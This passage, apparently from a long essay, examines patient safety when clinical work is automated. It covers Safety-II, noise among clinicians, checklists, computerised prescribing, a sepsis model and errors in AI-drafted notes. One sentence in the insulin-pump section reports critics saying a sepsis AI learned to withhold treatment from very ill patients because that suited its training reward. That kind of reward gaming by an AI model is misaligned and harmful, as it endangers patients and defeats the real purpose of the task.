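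A hypothetical clinic has 1,000 cases. In 100 of them, a problem arrives from elsewhere, such as an outdated drug list in a referral letter or a blood sample with the wrong name on it. Clinicians fix 60 of these problems and add 20 errors of their own, so there are 100 − 60 + 20 = 60 failures. The clinic replaces the clinicians with a machine that adds only 5 errors. However, the machine usually processes its data without checking whether it is correct, so it fixes only 10 of the 100 problems. Now there are 100 − 10 + 5 = 95 failures.

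A study that counted only the errors made in the clinic would report a fall of 75%. Failures would have risen by 58%.

The number of incoming problems is the same in both cases, so automation gains only if the errors it avoids exceed the rescues it loses. In the example, the machine avoids 15 errors and loses 50 rescues. More generally, let *P* be the number of incoming problems. Let *E* and *e* be the errors that clinicians and the machine add, and let *R* and *r* be the shares of incoming problems that they fix. The machine does better when

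*E* − *e* > *P*(*R* − *r*).

The right-hand side grows with *P*, so the comparison depends on how many problems arrive. If only 30 arrived and nothing else changed, clinicians and the machine would each have 32 failures. With fewer than 30, the machine would be safer. The same software could therefore make a screening programme with clean, standard data safer and an emergency department more dangerous. Deutsch and colleagues similarly say that rigid protocols may suit care with well-established practices and stable resources, but not care in which staff must cope with emergencies and shortages.

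The formula treats all failures as equally bad, but a hospital should accept losing ten rescues from trivial failures to prevent one fatal overdose. The formula also assumes that nobody later in the process catches the machine's errors. Whether clinicians do is a separate question.

The result changes if the machine works alongside the clinicians. If it catches 10 of their 20 errors and they still fix 60 incoming problems, failures fall from 60 to 50. This is a strong reason to add a check rather than remove a person, provided the check doesn't make people less careful.

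In Leape and colleagues' figures, nurses caught 86% of the 91 errors that were caught, or about 78. As a rough estimate, a machine that gave every drug exactly as it arrived from the pharmacy, without checking it, would miss all of these.

The errors a machine would avoid are harder to count. The researchers recorded 126 errors at the nurses' stage, but these included failures to stop someone else's mistake, which a machine that questions nothing would also let through. Fifty-five incidents involved errors at more than one stage. If each of those had at most one error at the nurses' stage, between 71 and 126 of the errors were the nurses' own.

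The machine could therefore do slightly worse than the nurses or much better, and any unrecorded catches would shift the comparison in the nurses' favor. Adding a simple allergy check and dose limits to the machine would recover some of the lost catches. Even this unusually detailed study can't settle whether the nurses prevented more errors than they made.

### Leveson's case against Safety-II

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, edited an early book on resilience engineering with Hollnagel and David Woods in 2006, but has since become a severe critic of Safety-II. In *Safety-III*, she argues that Safety-I never existed as Hollnagel describes it. Engineers have always tried to prevent accidents before they happen, and hospitals sterilise their instruments without waiting for an outbreak. Engineers also keep people in complex systems because people can deal with the unexpected.

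This complaint is fair as history, but it is weaker when applied to clinical AI, because some of its promoters do talk about doctors mainly as a source of mistakes.

Leveson also finds the phrase "going right" too vague to be useful. A chemical plant can meet its daily production quota while poisoning the surrounding land, so making more things go right doesn't necessarily make fewer things go wrong. Proponents of Safety-II therefore need to specify which successes count as safety, and any clear definition will probably mention harm.

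Leveson is also unconvinced that successes and failures happen in the same way. Everyone knows that drivers usually stop in time because they press the brake. After a collision, investigators need to know what was different.

This is right about brakes, but one of Leveson's own cases suggests that Hollnagel has a point. A nurse had never given a certain drug before a type of operation, and patients had come to no harm. Then the hospital introduced a new surgical procedure that required the drug. Nobody told the nurse, everyone assumed that someone else was giving it, and a patient was hurt. The nurse was doing the same thing that had worked before conditions changed, which closely fits the pattern that Hollnagel and colleagues describe.

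Leveson instead concludes from such cases that success teaches people very little about danger. When someone skips a step and nothing bad happens, they conclude that skipping it is safe. Operators used the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, hundreds of times before a design flaw caused a patient to receive a massive overdose. Barcodes stuck to a cart might likewise cause no trouble for months. I think this is her best argument, because it means studying ordinary work can make a dangerous habit look like expertise.

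Her alternative, Safety-III, defines safety as freedom from losses that the people concerned find unacceptable. Designers work out which system states could lead to those losses, then try to eliminate or control those states across the whole organisation. Where possible, they remove the hazard itself. For example, manufacturers can make the tubes for food, oxygen and drugs physically incompatible, so that nobody can connect the wrong ones. This prevents an error without preventing any adjustment a patient could need, so it is a clear exception to the claim that constraining variation also destroys success. Some differences between clinicians are also random variation that helps nobody.

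Leveson agrees that people rescue systems, but says they can do so only when the design lets them. They need to see that something is wrong, get accurate information in time, and have some means of acting on it. The operators at the Fukushima nuclear plant were highly trained, but they lost their instruments and controls when the tsunami flooded the electrical equipment in the basement.

In the invented clinic, the number of problems clinicians rescue depends partly on the records and software they use. Better records might raise it from 60 to 80, and software that hid the original referral letter might lower it to 30. Leveson credits this approach to design with aviation's safety record and calls the first attempts to use it in health care very promising. That is encouraging, but it isn't a controlled comparison with Safety-II or any other approach.

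### Can anyone test Safety-II?

Verhagen and colleagues are much more sympathetic to Safety-II, but they still concede that few people have developed and tested interventions based on it. Researchers who use FRAM often struggle to show that their studies improved the work they mapped. The method's handbook recommends "dampening" variability that is getting out of control, but gives little guidance on how to do so without going back to rules and barriers.

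They also see a paradox in judging Safety-II by counts of adverse events, since these are Safety-I's measure. They suggest assessing abilities such as learning and responding, perhaps with portfolios like those trainees use. That might help a hospital develop its staff, but it can't replace counting harm, because a theory of safety that made no prediction about harm would be of little use to patients. If adjustments keep patients safe, patients should come to more harm when staff can't make them.

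Supporters of Safety-II can also reinterpret other people's successes as evidence for it. The Michigan Keystone project reduced bloodstream infections from catheters with a checklist, a supply cart and a change of culture that gave nurses more authority. Although this looks like a success for standardisation, Verhagen and colleagues suggest that it may have worked partly because teams adapted the checklist to their own wards. They could be right, but testing this would require comparing wards that adapted it with wards that didn't. If successful checklists and successful improvisation both count as evidence for Safety-II, it's hard to see what would count against it.

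### Why "most care goes well" proves little

Hollnagel and colleagues observe that care usually goes right and conclude that this is because clinicians adjust. The conclusion doesn't follow, since care could also go right because the plan was good, the task was easy, or the patient's body tolerated a mistake.

In the Boston study, Leape and colleagues estimated that patients received about 700,000 doses of medication, with about five serious errors per 10,000 doses. Staff caught 91 errors, or one for every 7,700 doses. Even if they actually caught ten times as many, more than 99.8% of doses would have involved no catch. Most of those doses were presumably ordered correctly and reached the right patient in the usual way.

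Clinicians make other adjustments besides catches. A nurse might delay a dose until a patient returned from an X-ray, or find a substitute for a drug that had run out, and the researchers would have had no reason to record either. These small changes may be very common. Nobody knows how many prevent harm, how many merely save time, and how many create risks of their own.

The claim that "much of everyday safety" comes from clinicians is therefore well supported for dangerous errors in drug orders. Other clinicians often stop these errors, and in Boston they stopped nearly half of the doctors' dangerous orders. It is plausible that in places like emergency departments, much of the safety of all care comes from adjustments rather than sound plans and routine checks, but nobody has measured this.

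Even without a general answer, a hospital considering giving a task to a machine could roughly estimate how often staff doing that task fix problems that began elsewhere. For a few weeks, staff could log every such problem and what they did about it, and observers could check a sample. The hospital could then compare the fixes it might lose with the errors it hopes to avoid.

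## When does variation between clinicians harm patients?

Clinicians who adjust care to the patient may treat two people with the same diagnosis differently, and proponents of Safety-II value that flexibility. But care also varies for reasons unrelated to the patient, such as which doctor was on duty or how tired that doctor was. The strongest case for making care more uniform starts from this second kind of variation. Software looks like an obvious remedy because a fixed algorithm always gives the same answer for the same inputs.

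### Noise and bias

Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein (2021), in *Noise*, define noise as variability in judgments that should be identical. Two doctors who give identical patients different diagnoses are noisy, and so is one doctor whose decisions depend on the time of day. Bias is consistent error in one direction. Wahid, Fuller and Fuentes (2024), in *Precision in the Face of Noise*, illustrate the difference with the outlines that cancer doctors draw around a tumour before radiotherapy. If every doctor leaves out the same edge of the tumour, they share a bias. If some outlines are too large and others too small, the doctors are noisy, even if their average outline is right.

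A simple formula connects the two:

mean squared error = bias² + noise²

Suppose a tumour is 30 mm wide, and two doctors measure it as 31 mm and 37 mm. Their errors are 1 mm and 7 mm, and the average of the squared errors (1 and 49) is 25. The bias is the average error, 4 mm. The noise is the standard deviation of the errors, which is 3 mm because each measurement is 3 mm from the doctors' average of 34 mm. The squares of the bias and the noise, 16 and 9, add up to the average squared error of 25.

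The formula matters because random errors cancel out only in the average, and people tend to overlook that each patient gets just one of the judgments. Dlugos, Mazwi and colleagues (2025), in *Noise is an underrecognized problem in medical decision making*, give the example of referrals for coronary angiography, an X-ray test of the heart's arteries. A region's overall referral rate could look about right even if some patients had the test unnecessarily and others who needed it went without.

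Noise has several sources. One doctor may consistently draw larger outlines than a colleague, which Kahneman and his co-authors call level noise. Doctors may also respond differently to particular kinds of case (pattern noise), and the same doctor may judge a case differently when tired or rushed (occasion noise).

Hospitals can measure noise without knowing the right answer, because they only need several judgments of the same case (Hai-Jew, 2023, *Book review*). This avoids some of the disagreement among reviewers about what counts as an error. If two doctors give incompatible diagnoses for one patient, at least one of them is wrong, even if nobody can tell which.

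Dlugos and colleagues found only 14 studies that showed noise in doctors' decisions, partly because they searched for the words "noise" and "random variability", which few medical researchers use. In one of the studies, surgeons judged 19 written cases twice. In 12 of the cases, at least a fifth of the answers changed the second time. More than 90% of the surgeons agreed with one another in only five cases.

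More than 95% of the surgeons agreed on eight of the nine control cases, so most of the noise was in contested decisions. Some of those decisions may be contested because operating and waiting are about equally good, in which case a surgeon who switches between them may not harm the patient. Dlugos and colleagues say that the effect of noise on patients' outcomes is unknown.

### Colonoscopy

Researchers do know a good deal about outcomes for colonoscopy. A doctor's adenoma detection rate (ADR) is the share of their screening colonoscopies in which they find at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer. In *Adenoma Detection Rate and Risk of Colorectal Cancer and Death*, Corley, Jensen and colleagues (2014) calculated the ADRs of 136 gastroenterologists in northern California from records of 314,872 colonoscopies. The rates ranged from 7.4% to 52.5%.

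They then looked for patients who developed bowel cancer between six months and ten years after the examination. They found 712, of whom 147 died of it. The more adenomas a doctor found, the fewer of that doctor's patients later had cancer.

| Doctor's ADR | Later cancers per 10,000 patients per year |
|---|---|
| 7.4–19.1% | 9.8 |
| 19.1–23.9% | 8.6 |
| 23.9–28.4% | 8.0 |
| 28.4–33.5% | 7.0 |
| 33.5–52.5% | 4.8 |

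After adjusting for age, sex, other illnesses and the reason for the examination, Corley and colleagues found that patients of the top fifth of doctors had a 48% lower risk of a later cancer, and a 62% lower risk of dying from one, than patients of the bottom fifth.

The doctors with high rates probably didn't just have patients with more adenomas. Those patients should then have had more cancer later, and they had less. Doctors who found many adenomas in routine screening also tended to find many in patients with symptoms, which also suggests that the difference lay with the doctor. But the study was observational, and the researchers couldn't adjust for how well each patient's bowel had been cleaned. Doctors who miss adenomas may also be worse at removing the ones they find.

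A better test is whether a doctor's patients develop fewer cancers when the doctor improves. A Polish study tested this with 789 physicians and 485,615 patients, according to the Institut national du cancer's *Adenoma Detection Rates by Physicians and Subsequent Colorectal Cancer Risk*. Healio (2025) reports that improvement was associated with fewer cancers for doctors who started with an adenoma detection rate below 26%, but not for those who started higher. The benefit may therefore level off, although Corley and colleagues found no sign of this in California.

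Making colonoscopy more uniform would achieve very little by itself. The five cancer rates in the table average 7.6. If every doctor had performed like those in the middle group, the rate would have been 8.0, which is no better. Patients benefit when the weakest doctors improve, but they would be worse off if the best became average. Training has helped many doctors, but considerable differences remain, according to the European Society of Gastrointestinal Endoscopy's *Use of computer-assisted detection (CADe) colonoscopy in colorectal cancer screening and surveillance*. This is why many gastroenterologists are interested in software that raises detection rates.

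### Standardisation in Michigan and in surgery

The best-known success of standardisation is the Michigan Keystone project, which targeted infections from central lines, the catheters that intensive care staff place in a large vein. Relias Media's *Catheter-Related Bloodstream Infections* lists five steps: washing hands, using full sterile barriers, cleaning the skin with chlorhexidine, avoiding the groin as an insertion site, and removing lines the patient no longer needs.

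AHRQ's *Hand washing, barrier protection, and other procedures can reduce catheter-related bloodstream infections* reports that the average infection rate fell from 7.7 to 1.4 per 1,000 days of catheter use after 16 to 18 months. The median unit's rate fell from 2.7 to zero within three months. AHRQ PSNet's *Sustaining reductions in catheter related bloodstream infections in Michigan intensive care units* (2011) reports that rates were still low a further 18 months later.

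The original study had no control group, so it couldn't prove that the programme caused the fall in infections. *Explaining Matching Michigan* concludes from later controlled studies that the effect was probably real. In a randomised trial outside Michigan, hospitals that used the programme reduced infections faster than the general downward trend.

It's less clear which part of the programme worked. Peter Pronovost, who led it, acknowledged in American Medical News (2007) that the extra attention to infections may have mattered more than the specific steps. *The NASSS framework for ex post theorisation of technology-supported change in healthcare* calls the "simple checklist" explanation a myth.

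Teams did have some room for the local adaptation that Verhagen and colleagues think may have helped. According to *Optimising the community-based approach to healthcare improvement*, the 103 participating units could choose the order in which they introduced the measures and change details such as the tools' formatting, but the measures themselves were standard. These steps also suit standardisation unusually well, because no patient benefits when a doctor skips handwashing. Doctors were told to "avoid" veins in the groin but weren't forbidden to use them. That step was the most likely to need an exception, because some patients have no other usable vein.

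Surgical checklists have a more mixed record. In 2009 Haynes and colleagues reported results from eight hospitals that introduced the World Health Organization's 19-item list, which has the team stop and confirm details such as the patient's identity and the site of the operation. Deaths within 30 days fell from 1.5% to 0.8% and complications from 11% to 7%, according to Patient Safety Solutions' *What's New in the Patient Safety World*.

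Many health systems then adopted checklists, including Ontario's. In *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada*, Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues (2014) compared surgical outcomes at 101 hospitals there in the three months before they began using a checklist and the three months after. The hospitals performed 109,341 operations before the change and 106,370 after, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Surgical safety checklists may not improve patient outcomes after all*. The complication rate went from 3.86% to 3.82%, which wasn't a significant change. The death rate, 0.71% beforehand, didn't change significantly either.

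One explanation is that many Ontario teams weren't using the checklist, although the hospitals reported compliance close to 100%. The Hospitalist's *Self-reported ‘100%’ compliance unlikely* describes an editorial in which Lucian Leape, who led the Boston study of drug errors, found that figure implausible. If Leape is right, surgical practice was less standardised than the hospitals' records suggest. Three months may also be too short for teams to change how they work together.

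Ontario may also have had fewer deaths and complications for the checklist to prevent. Patients in the eight hospitals were about twice as likely to die as patients in Ontario, and nearly three times as likely to have a recorded complication, though the second gap may partly come from Ontario's use of administrative records. The eight hospitals may instead have improved because of a change in culture that accompanied the checklist, which a government policy can't easily reproduce. Some leaders of the Canadian rollout objected in Longwoods to the Ontario study's methods and conclusions, but they had their own work to defend.

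Both studies compared the same hospitals before and after they adopted a checklist, so neither is strong evidence about what a checklist does when teams use it properly. The Ontario study is better evidence about what patients can expect when a whole health system adopts one, and it found no detectable benefit.

### When a fixed rule beats a clinician

Hand washing is right for every patient, but the right dose of a drug often differs from patient to patient. Suppose half of patients need a dose of 8 and half need 12, and a hospital gives everyone 10. This removes all the noise, but each patient gets 2 too much or 2 too little, so the mean squared error is 4.

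Suppose instead that a clinician tailors the dose. On average she gives 8 to patients who need 8 and 12 to patients who need 12, so she has no bias, but her individual doses vary around those averages. If the standard deviation is 1, her mean squared error is 1, much lower than the rule's. If it is 3, her mean squared error is 9, and patients would be safer with the fixed dose, as they would be at any standard deviation above 2.

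More generally, if patients' needs have variance *N*, a fixed dose at the average has a mean squared error of *N*. A clinician does better only when

bias² + noise² < *N*.

The same clinician could therefore be worth trusting on one decision and not on another. When patients need nearly the same thing, *N* is small, and even slight noise makes tailoring worse than following the rule. A fairly erratic clinician can still do better than the rule when patients' needs differ widely.

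Instead of relying on the rule or a single clinician, a hospital could average the judgments of several clinicians, which Sibony and Sunstein's summary of *Noise* recommends as a way to reduce noise. If three clinicians choose doses independently, each with a standard deviation of 3, the mean squared error of their average is 9 ÷ 3 = 3, lower than the rule's 4.

Or it could start from the standard dose of 10 and move 30% of the way towards what one such clinician suggests. The mean squared error is then about 2.8, lower than for the clinician alone (9) or the rule alone (4). Even a clinician whose doses are too noisy to use alone knows something about the patient that the rule doesn't use. A better rule could use that information too. If a blood test perfectly identified who needs 8 and who needs 12, a computer could get every dose right.

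The example assumes that an overdose is as bad as an underdose of the same size, and that an error of 2 is four times as bad as an error of 1. For a drug that is deadly in excess, a hospital should worry more about the clinician's occasional very high doses than it would under these assumptions.

### Telling useful variation from noise

Variation protects patients when it tracks their needs; otherwise it is harmless at best and often does damage. One clinician usually shows both kinds. In the example, patients' needs account for a variance of 4 in each clinician's doses. Noise adds 1 for the clinician with a standard deviation of 1, for a total of 5, and 9 for the clinician with a standard deviation of 3, for a total of 13. A manager who saw only the totals couldn't tell how much of the variance was noise.

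Abaluck, Agha and colleagues (2020), in *Fixing Misallocation with Guidelines*, studied how doctors decide whether to give blood thinners to patients with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat that can cause strokes. They used data from eight randomised trials to estimate which patients benefit most, and found that doctors who departed from the guidelines were mostly not responding to those differences. They estimate that stricter adherence could prevent 24% more strokes.

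This is some of the best evidence against trusting clinicians' adjustments, but it covers only differences the researchers could measure. A doctor might have withheld the drug because a patient kept falling, or because the patient didn't want it, and the trial data may not have included either reason.

In *Trust Me, I'm a Doctor?*, Shahn and Stensrud (2026) propose a way to test whether doctors' treatment choices track who benefits, without knowing the doctors' reasons. The test compares patients' results under usual care with what would happen if doctors treated everyone or no one. Suppose 60% of patients would do well if all were treated and 50% if none were, and doctors treat 30%. If doctors chose those patients at random, 0.3 × 60% + 0.7 × 50% = 53% would do well. If 55% actually do well, the doctors' choices must partly track who benefits.

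These doctors still do worse than a rule of treating everyone, which would give 60%. Shahn and Stensrud also calculate the largest share of appointments that could be with a doctor who at least matches that rule. It equals usual care's gain over treating no one divided by the rule's gain over treating no one, which here is 5 ÷ 10, or half. The calculation assumes that no doctor does worse than treating no one, and that doctors who treat more readily don't see systematically different patients. Where usual care beats both treating everyone and treating no one, as in a textbook lung cancer example they cite, patients are on average better off following their doctors than either rule.

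Doctors making the same decision can also differ in how well their choices match patients' needs. *Machine Predictions and Human Decisions with Variation in Payoffs and Skill* (2020) found that knowing a doctor had prescribed an antibiotic helped predict the patient's laboratory result more for some doctors than for others. This is an imperfect measure of skill, because a doctor might correctly suspect that a patient has no bacterial infection and prescribe anyway. But if much of the difference is skill, a single prescribing rule could help some doctors' patients and harm those of other doctors.

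## What new errors appear when clinical work is automated?

A prescribing rule removes the differences between doctors, but somebody has to write the rule, build it into software and enter each patient's details, and any step can go wrong. In the invented clinic described earlier, the machine introduced 5 new errors. Research on automation gives some idea of where such errors come from and how common they are.

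### Bainbridge's ironies

Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist who studied the operators of industrial plants, gave the classic account in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). She described designers who think operators are unreliable and try to eliminate them. But the designers' own errors can become a major source of trouble. Designers also automate only what they know how to automate, which leaves the operator with "an arbitrary collection of tasks" and little support for doing them.

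The tasks left to people are mostly watching the machine and taking over when it fails. Bainbridge thought people were badly suited to both. Experiments on vigilance had shown that even a highly motivated person can't keep watching a display for more than about half an hour when little happens on it. Making operators write down the readings doesn't solve this, because people can copy numbers without noticing what they are. Taking over is hard because the operator hasn't been following the process and needs time to work out what state it is in. The machine may also have been compensating for a growing fault, which made the fault harder to see.

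Bainbridge saw a more serious irony in asking people to check a machine installed because it makes better decisions than they do. If human judgement wasn't good enough to make the decisions, it's unclear how it could be good enough to check them.

Some of this applies poorly to medicine. A doctor checking an AI-written note was in the room and heard what the patient said, whereas Bainbridge's operators depended on their instruments. The vigilance argument also depends on failures being rare. Someone checking the output of mediocre software will find plenty to correct, but staying vigilant gets harder as the software improves.

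### The substitution argument

Planners often decide what to automate by listing the functions in a job and assigning each to whichever does it better, the person or the machine. The approach goes back to the psychologist Paul Fitts in 1951, and engineers call the lists "MABA-MABA", for "men are better at, machines are better at". Dekker and Woods (2002), in *MABA-MABA or Abracadabra?*, object that automating one task changes the rest of the work, and that people have to adapt their skills and routines to the change.

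Hollnagel and Dekker (2024), in *The ironies of 'human factors'*, describe new computerised monitors in heart surgery that couldn't show anaesthetists rapid changes in blood pressure without a long set-up before every operation. Technicians plugged in the cables, labelled each channel, zeroed the sensors, assigned the channels to a window and called it up. A tired technician could get any of these steps wrong. Staff began to call the result the "normal" screen, although someone had to rebuild it each time.

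The argument gives good reason to distrust forecasts that add up the error rates of people and machines measured separately. The earlier formula for when a machine outperforms clinicians has this weakness if a hospital uses figures from before the change, because new software can alter how many problems arrive and how many the staff fix. But the argument doesn't show that automation makes care worse overall. If a study compares patients treated with and without the machine, its result will include the effects of any new tasks.

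### Following errors through one machine

In *Human Factors of Using Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*, Sujan, Furniss and colleagues (2020) examined a hypothetical insulin pump for a diabetic patient in intensive care. The pump checks the barcodes for the patient, nurse, prescription and syringe, then starts without a final human confirmation. It measures blood sugar continuously and learns how much insulin the patient needs. Nurses would no longer mistype infusion rates, but the patient could still get the wrong dose in other ways.

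Designers could give the software a poor goal. Sujan and colleagues mention an AI for treating sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, that critics said had apparently learned not to treat very ill patients. Withholding treatment suited the reward its developers had used in training. The software could also receive wrong data. If a blood sugar sensor read too high, an automated pump would give too much insulin every time. And if someone in the pharmacy put the wrong label on a syringe during set-up, the barcodes would still match, so scanning them would not catch the mistake.

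Errors can also occur at handover, when the pump can't control the patient's blood sugar and a nurse has to take over. Designers must decide how early the alarm should sound, who should receive it and what information it should include. A late alarm gives the nurse little time to prepare. If a patient needed unusually tight control and the pump didn't provide it, clinicians who had seen it manage similar patients well might not check, and so miss the problem. This would be automation bias.

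The pump could also stop nurses from giving a drug before a doctor has prescribed it. Nurses told the researchers that they sometimes do this and then follow up with the doctor to get the prescription. This breaks the rules, but it can get an urgent drug to a patient sooner. Sujan and colleagues suggest letting nurses override the pump's prescription requirement and sending the doctor automatic reminders to write one.

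The analysis draws on work with a small clinical team and interviews with ten other clinicians. It identifies plausible errors but can't show how often they would happen.

### What happened when hospitals computerised prescribing

Ordinary hospital software has a longer record than AI. Computerised ordering, in which doctors type prescriptions, ends errors from bad handwriting. But *Role of Computerized Physician Order Entry Systems in Facilitating Medication Errors* (Koppel, Metlay and colleagues, 2005) found 22 ways in which one hospital's system made errors more likely. For example, the screen listed doses in the sizes the pharmacy stocked, and junior doctors took these for recommended doses. If patients usually needed 20 or 30 mg of a drug that the pharmacy kept in 10 mg units, a doctor might order 10 mg. The researchers relied heavily on what staff reported, and they didn't measure whether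 total errors rose or fell.

Han, Carcillo and colleagues (2005), in *Unexpected Increased Mortality After Implementation of a Commercially Sold Computerized Physician Order Entry System*, studied children transferred to a Pittsburgh children's hospital for specialist care. In the 13 months before the hospital introduced computerised ordering, 39 of 1,394 children died (2.8%), compared with 36 of 548 (6.6%) in the five months afterwards.

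Han and colleagues had a plausible explanation. Staff used to order drugs while a child was still on the way to the hospital, but the new system didn't accept orders until the child had arrived and been registered. Doctors and nurses also spent more time at computers and less at the bedside.

A children's hospital in Seattle introduced the same commercial system with a different result. Del Beccaro, Jeffries and colleagues (2006) reported in *Computerized Provider Order Entry Implementation* that the death rate in its intensive care unit went from 4.2% to 3.5%, which wasn't a significant change. Before the switch, the hospital's staff had prepared sets of common intensive care orders so that doctors could enter them quickly.

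Each study compared one hospital before and after the change, and other things may have differed between the two periods. The five-month period was also short and may mostly have captured the disruption of a hurried introduction. Together, the studies suggest that the danger depended less on the software than on how each hospital fitted it into urgent care.

Barcode checks are a clearer success. Poon, Keohane and colleagues (2010), in *Effect of Bar-Code Technology on the Safety of Medication Administration*, had observers watch nurses at a Boston hospital give 14,041 doses on units with and without barcode scanning. Timing errors aside, nurses made errors in 11.5% of doses without scanning and 6.8% with it. Errors that could have harmed the patient fell from 3.1% of doses to 1.6%.

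These figures include any workarounds and new mistakes that the observers saw, so they are strong evidence against the idea that automation merely moves errors around. Scanning may have worked so well because the task is narrow and the right answer is usually known in advance.

### A sepsis model that missed most cases

Epic, a large American supplier of hospital record systems, built a model that warned staff when a patient might be developing sepsis, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested it on about 38,000 hospital stays in Michigan.

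Wong and colleagues measured the area under the curve, which is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Random guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect model would score 1. They found 0.63, whereas Epic had reported at least 0.76. At the alert threshold they tested, the model missed 67% of the patients with sepsis and still raised alerts in 18% of all hospital stays.

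Sánchez points out that routine use hadn't revealed the problem. A nurse can tell that an alert is false when the patient is sitting up and eating lunch, but nobody at the bedside can see that a model is missing two-thirds of cases across a hospital until someone collects the results.

Epic has since replaced the version of the model that received that score. STAT, a health news outlet, reported in 2022 that the company had redesigned the model and was advising hospitals to train it on their own patients' data. The new version also relied less on antibiotic orders, which are a poor early warning because doctors usually place them after they suspect an infection.

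### Errors in AI-written notes

The newest evidence concerns AI scribes, which listen to a consultation and draft the clinical note. Cheng (2026), in *Artificial intelligence (AI) scribes showed mixed effects on documentation time*, summarises a trial in which two scribes brought some improvement in measures of burnout, but both made clinically significant errors. *Transforming Cardiology with AI* reports that the cardiologists who wrote it looked at patients more and spent about 30% less time on documentation.

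In *One note in three*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) ran the same 142 consultations through three commercial scribes. Most were recordings of real clinicians with actors as patients, or other existing test conversations, and the researchers wrote 40 themselves. An AI model then searched the 565 notes for possible errors and rated their importance. Two AI reviewers, one of them the same model, tried to refute the errors rated important enough to review, and a third model settled disagreements. After this review, 31.3% of the notes still had at least one error. The table shows some of the larger groups of errors.

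| Type of error | Example | Consultations affected (of 142) |
|---|---|---|
| Invented name or sex | A patient whose name was inaudible became "Gemzar", a chemotherapy brand | 34 |
| Missing or wrong allergies and medicines | Up to two 500 mg paracetamol tablets per dose became 500 mg | 33 |
| Missing diagnosis (one product only) | The doctor suspected gastroenteritis, but the note gave only the advice | 22 |
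| Invented date | "Yesterday" became a specific calendar date | 17 |
| Planned test recorded as done | A heart tracing still to be arranged became one performed that day | 11 |
| Invented physical examination | A telephone call produced examination findings | 10 |

Some of these errors would be rarer in a clinic, because the software could take the patient's name and the date from existing records. Excluding invented identities and dates lowers the share of notes with an error to 24.8%.

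The total also depends heavily on how strict the reviewers are. Fox and colleagues found errors in 28% to 97% of a sample of the notes, depending on the standard. Two clinicians upheld 32 of the 33 errors they checked, but they also accepted all 13 that the AI panel had rejected. The strict count may be too low, or clinicians may readily agree when someone shows them a possible error. Fox's company, Composo, sells tools for evaluating AI, so it has an interest in the subject, although the study tested none of its products.

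Doctors reviewing their own patients' notes found fewer serious problems. In *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026), doctors at a Californian health system assessed 356 AI drafts from the summer of 2024. About two-thirds had no problems, 11.5% contained something the AI had made up, and 5.3% contained an error that could have caused serious harm if uncorrected. One draft included an instruction for a patient with ankle pain to start taking aspirin, which the doctor hadn't proposed. The doctors were volunteers and early adopters, and today's AI scribes may well be better.

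The same caution applies to Ontario. The Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026) found that most of the scribes approved for purchase had produced inaccurate notes during testing. The tests used only two simulated conversations, according to Ars Technica's *Your doctor’s AI notetaker may be making things up, Ontario audit finds* (2026). Will Falk, a health consultant quoted by Canadian Healthcare Technology (2026), objected that the tests were also several years old. But complaints about scribes in use are recent. Stanciuc's *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records* (2026) reports such errors in England, where Healthwatch England found problems with scribes that no regulator treats as medical devices.

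These error rates mean little unless we know how often people make mistakes in notes. Fox and colleagues cite a study by a scribe company that found invented content in 31% of its AI notes and 20% of doctors' notes for the same consultations. They also cite a comparison in which human note-takers beat eleven AI scribes on every aspect of quality. That comparison covered only five cases, and raters using a similar scale have sometimes barely agreed with one another. AI scribes probably still write somewhat worse notes than careful people, but the size of the gap is uncertain.

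The kind of error matters as well as the number, because some errors are harder to spot. The cardiologists' scribe once turned pantoprazole, a stomach drug, into the Dutch for "plant care", which any doctor would notice. Half the correct dose of paracetamol, or a normal result from an examination that never happened, looks like an ordinary entry. Of the 960 drafts with editing data in the Californian pilot, doctors left 14.9% unchanged. Some of those were presumably fine, but nobody knows how many contained errors.

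Correcting AI-drafted notes is a new task for the doctors who edit them. *Clinicians’ rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes* found that clinicians whose notes involve more complex reasoning reported spending more effort fixing errors and restoring missing details. Some used the AI scribe only for the sections they trusted.

An uncorrected error can also affect later care. In one of Fox and colleagues' consultations, a patient with chest pain answered a question about allergies inaudibly, and the scribe recorded an allergy to aspirin. If that note entered a real record, the patient might not be given aspirin, a standard treatment, during a later heart attack. Software that checks drugs against allergies would make this more likely, because it would treat the false entry as true. A scribe can therefore save one doctor time while causing problems for others who later rely on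 the record.

### What the AI leaves out

An omission is harder for a doctor to spot in a note than an invented examination, because nothing on the page shows that something is missing. Omissions were the most common problem in the Californian pilot, affecting 18% of drafts. The doctors typically assessed a draft about four hours after the visit, so they could have missed omissions of details they had also forgotten. *Evaluating the Usability, Technical Performance, and Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence Scribes* found omissions in the output of all six products it compared.

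Medical advice from large language models (LLMs), AI models trained on text, has a similar weakness. *First, Do NOHARM* (Wu et al., 2025) tested 31 models on 100 real cases in which a primary care doctor had asked a specialist for advice. Experts had rated how helpful or harmful each possible action would be. The advice risked severe harm in up to 22.2% of cases, depending on the model. Omissions, such as not recommending a test the patient needed, made up 76.6% of the errors.

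The best models still gave safer advice than generalist doctors did, so an AI can be an improvement even if it makes dangerous errors. But a doctor who checks only whether each recommendation is sensible will miss omissions, which are the most common kind of error.

### When two checks fail together

Hospitals often guard against error with a second opinion. Suppose two readers each miss 10% of cancers. If their misses are independent, both miss a cancer only 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of the time. If the two readers are copies of one AI model given the same scan and settings, they miss the same 10%, so the second reading catches none of the cancers the first one missed.

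Most pairs fall somewhere between these extremes. If each reader misses a share *p* of cases, and the correlation between their misses is *c*, the share that both miss is

*p*² + *c* × *p*(1 − *p*).

With *p* at 10% and *c* at 0.5, the two readers together miss 5.5% of the cancers. One reader alone would miss 10%, and two independent readers would together miss 1%.

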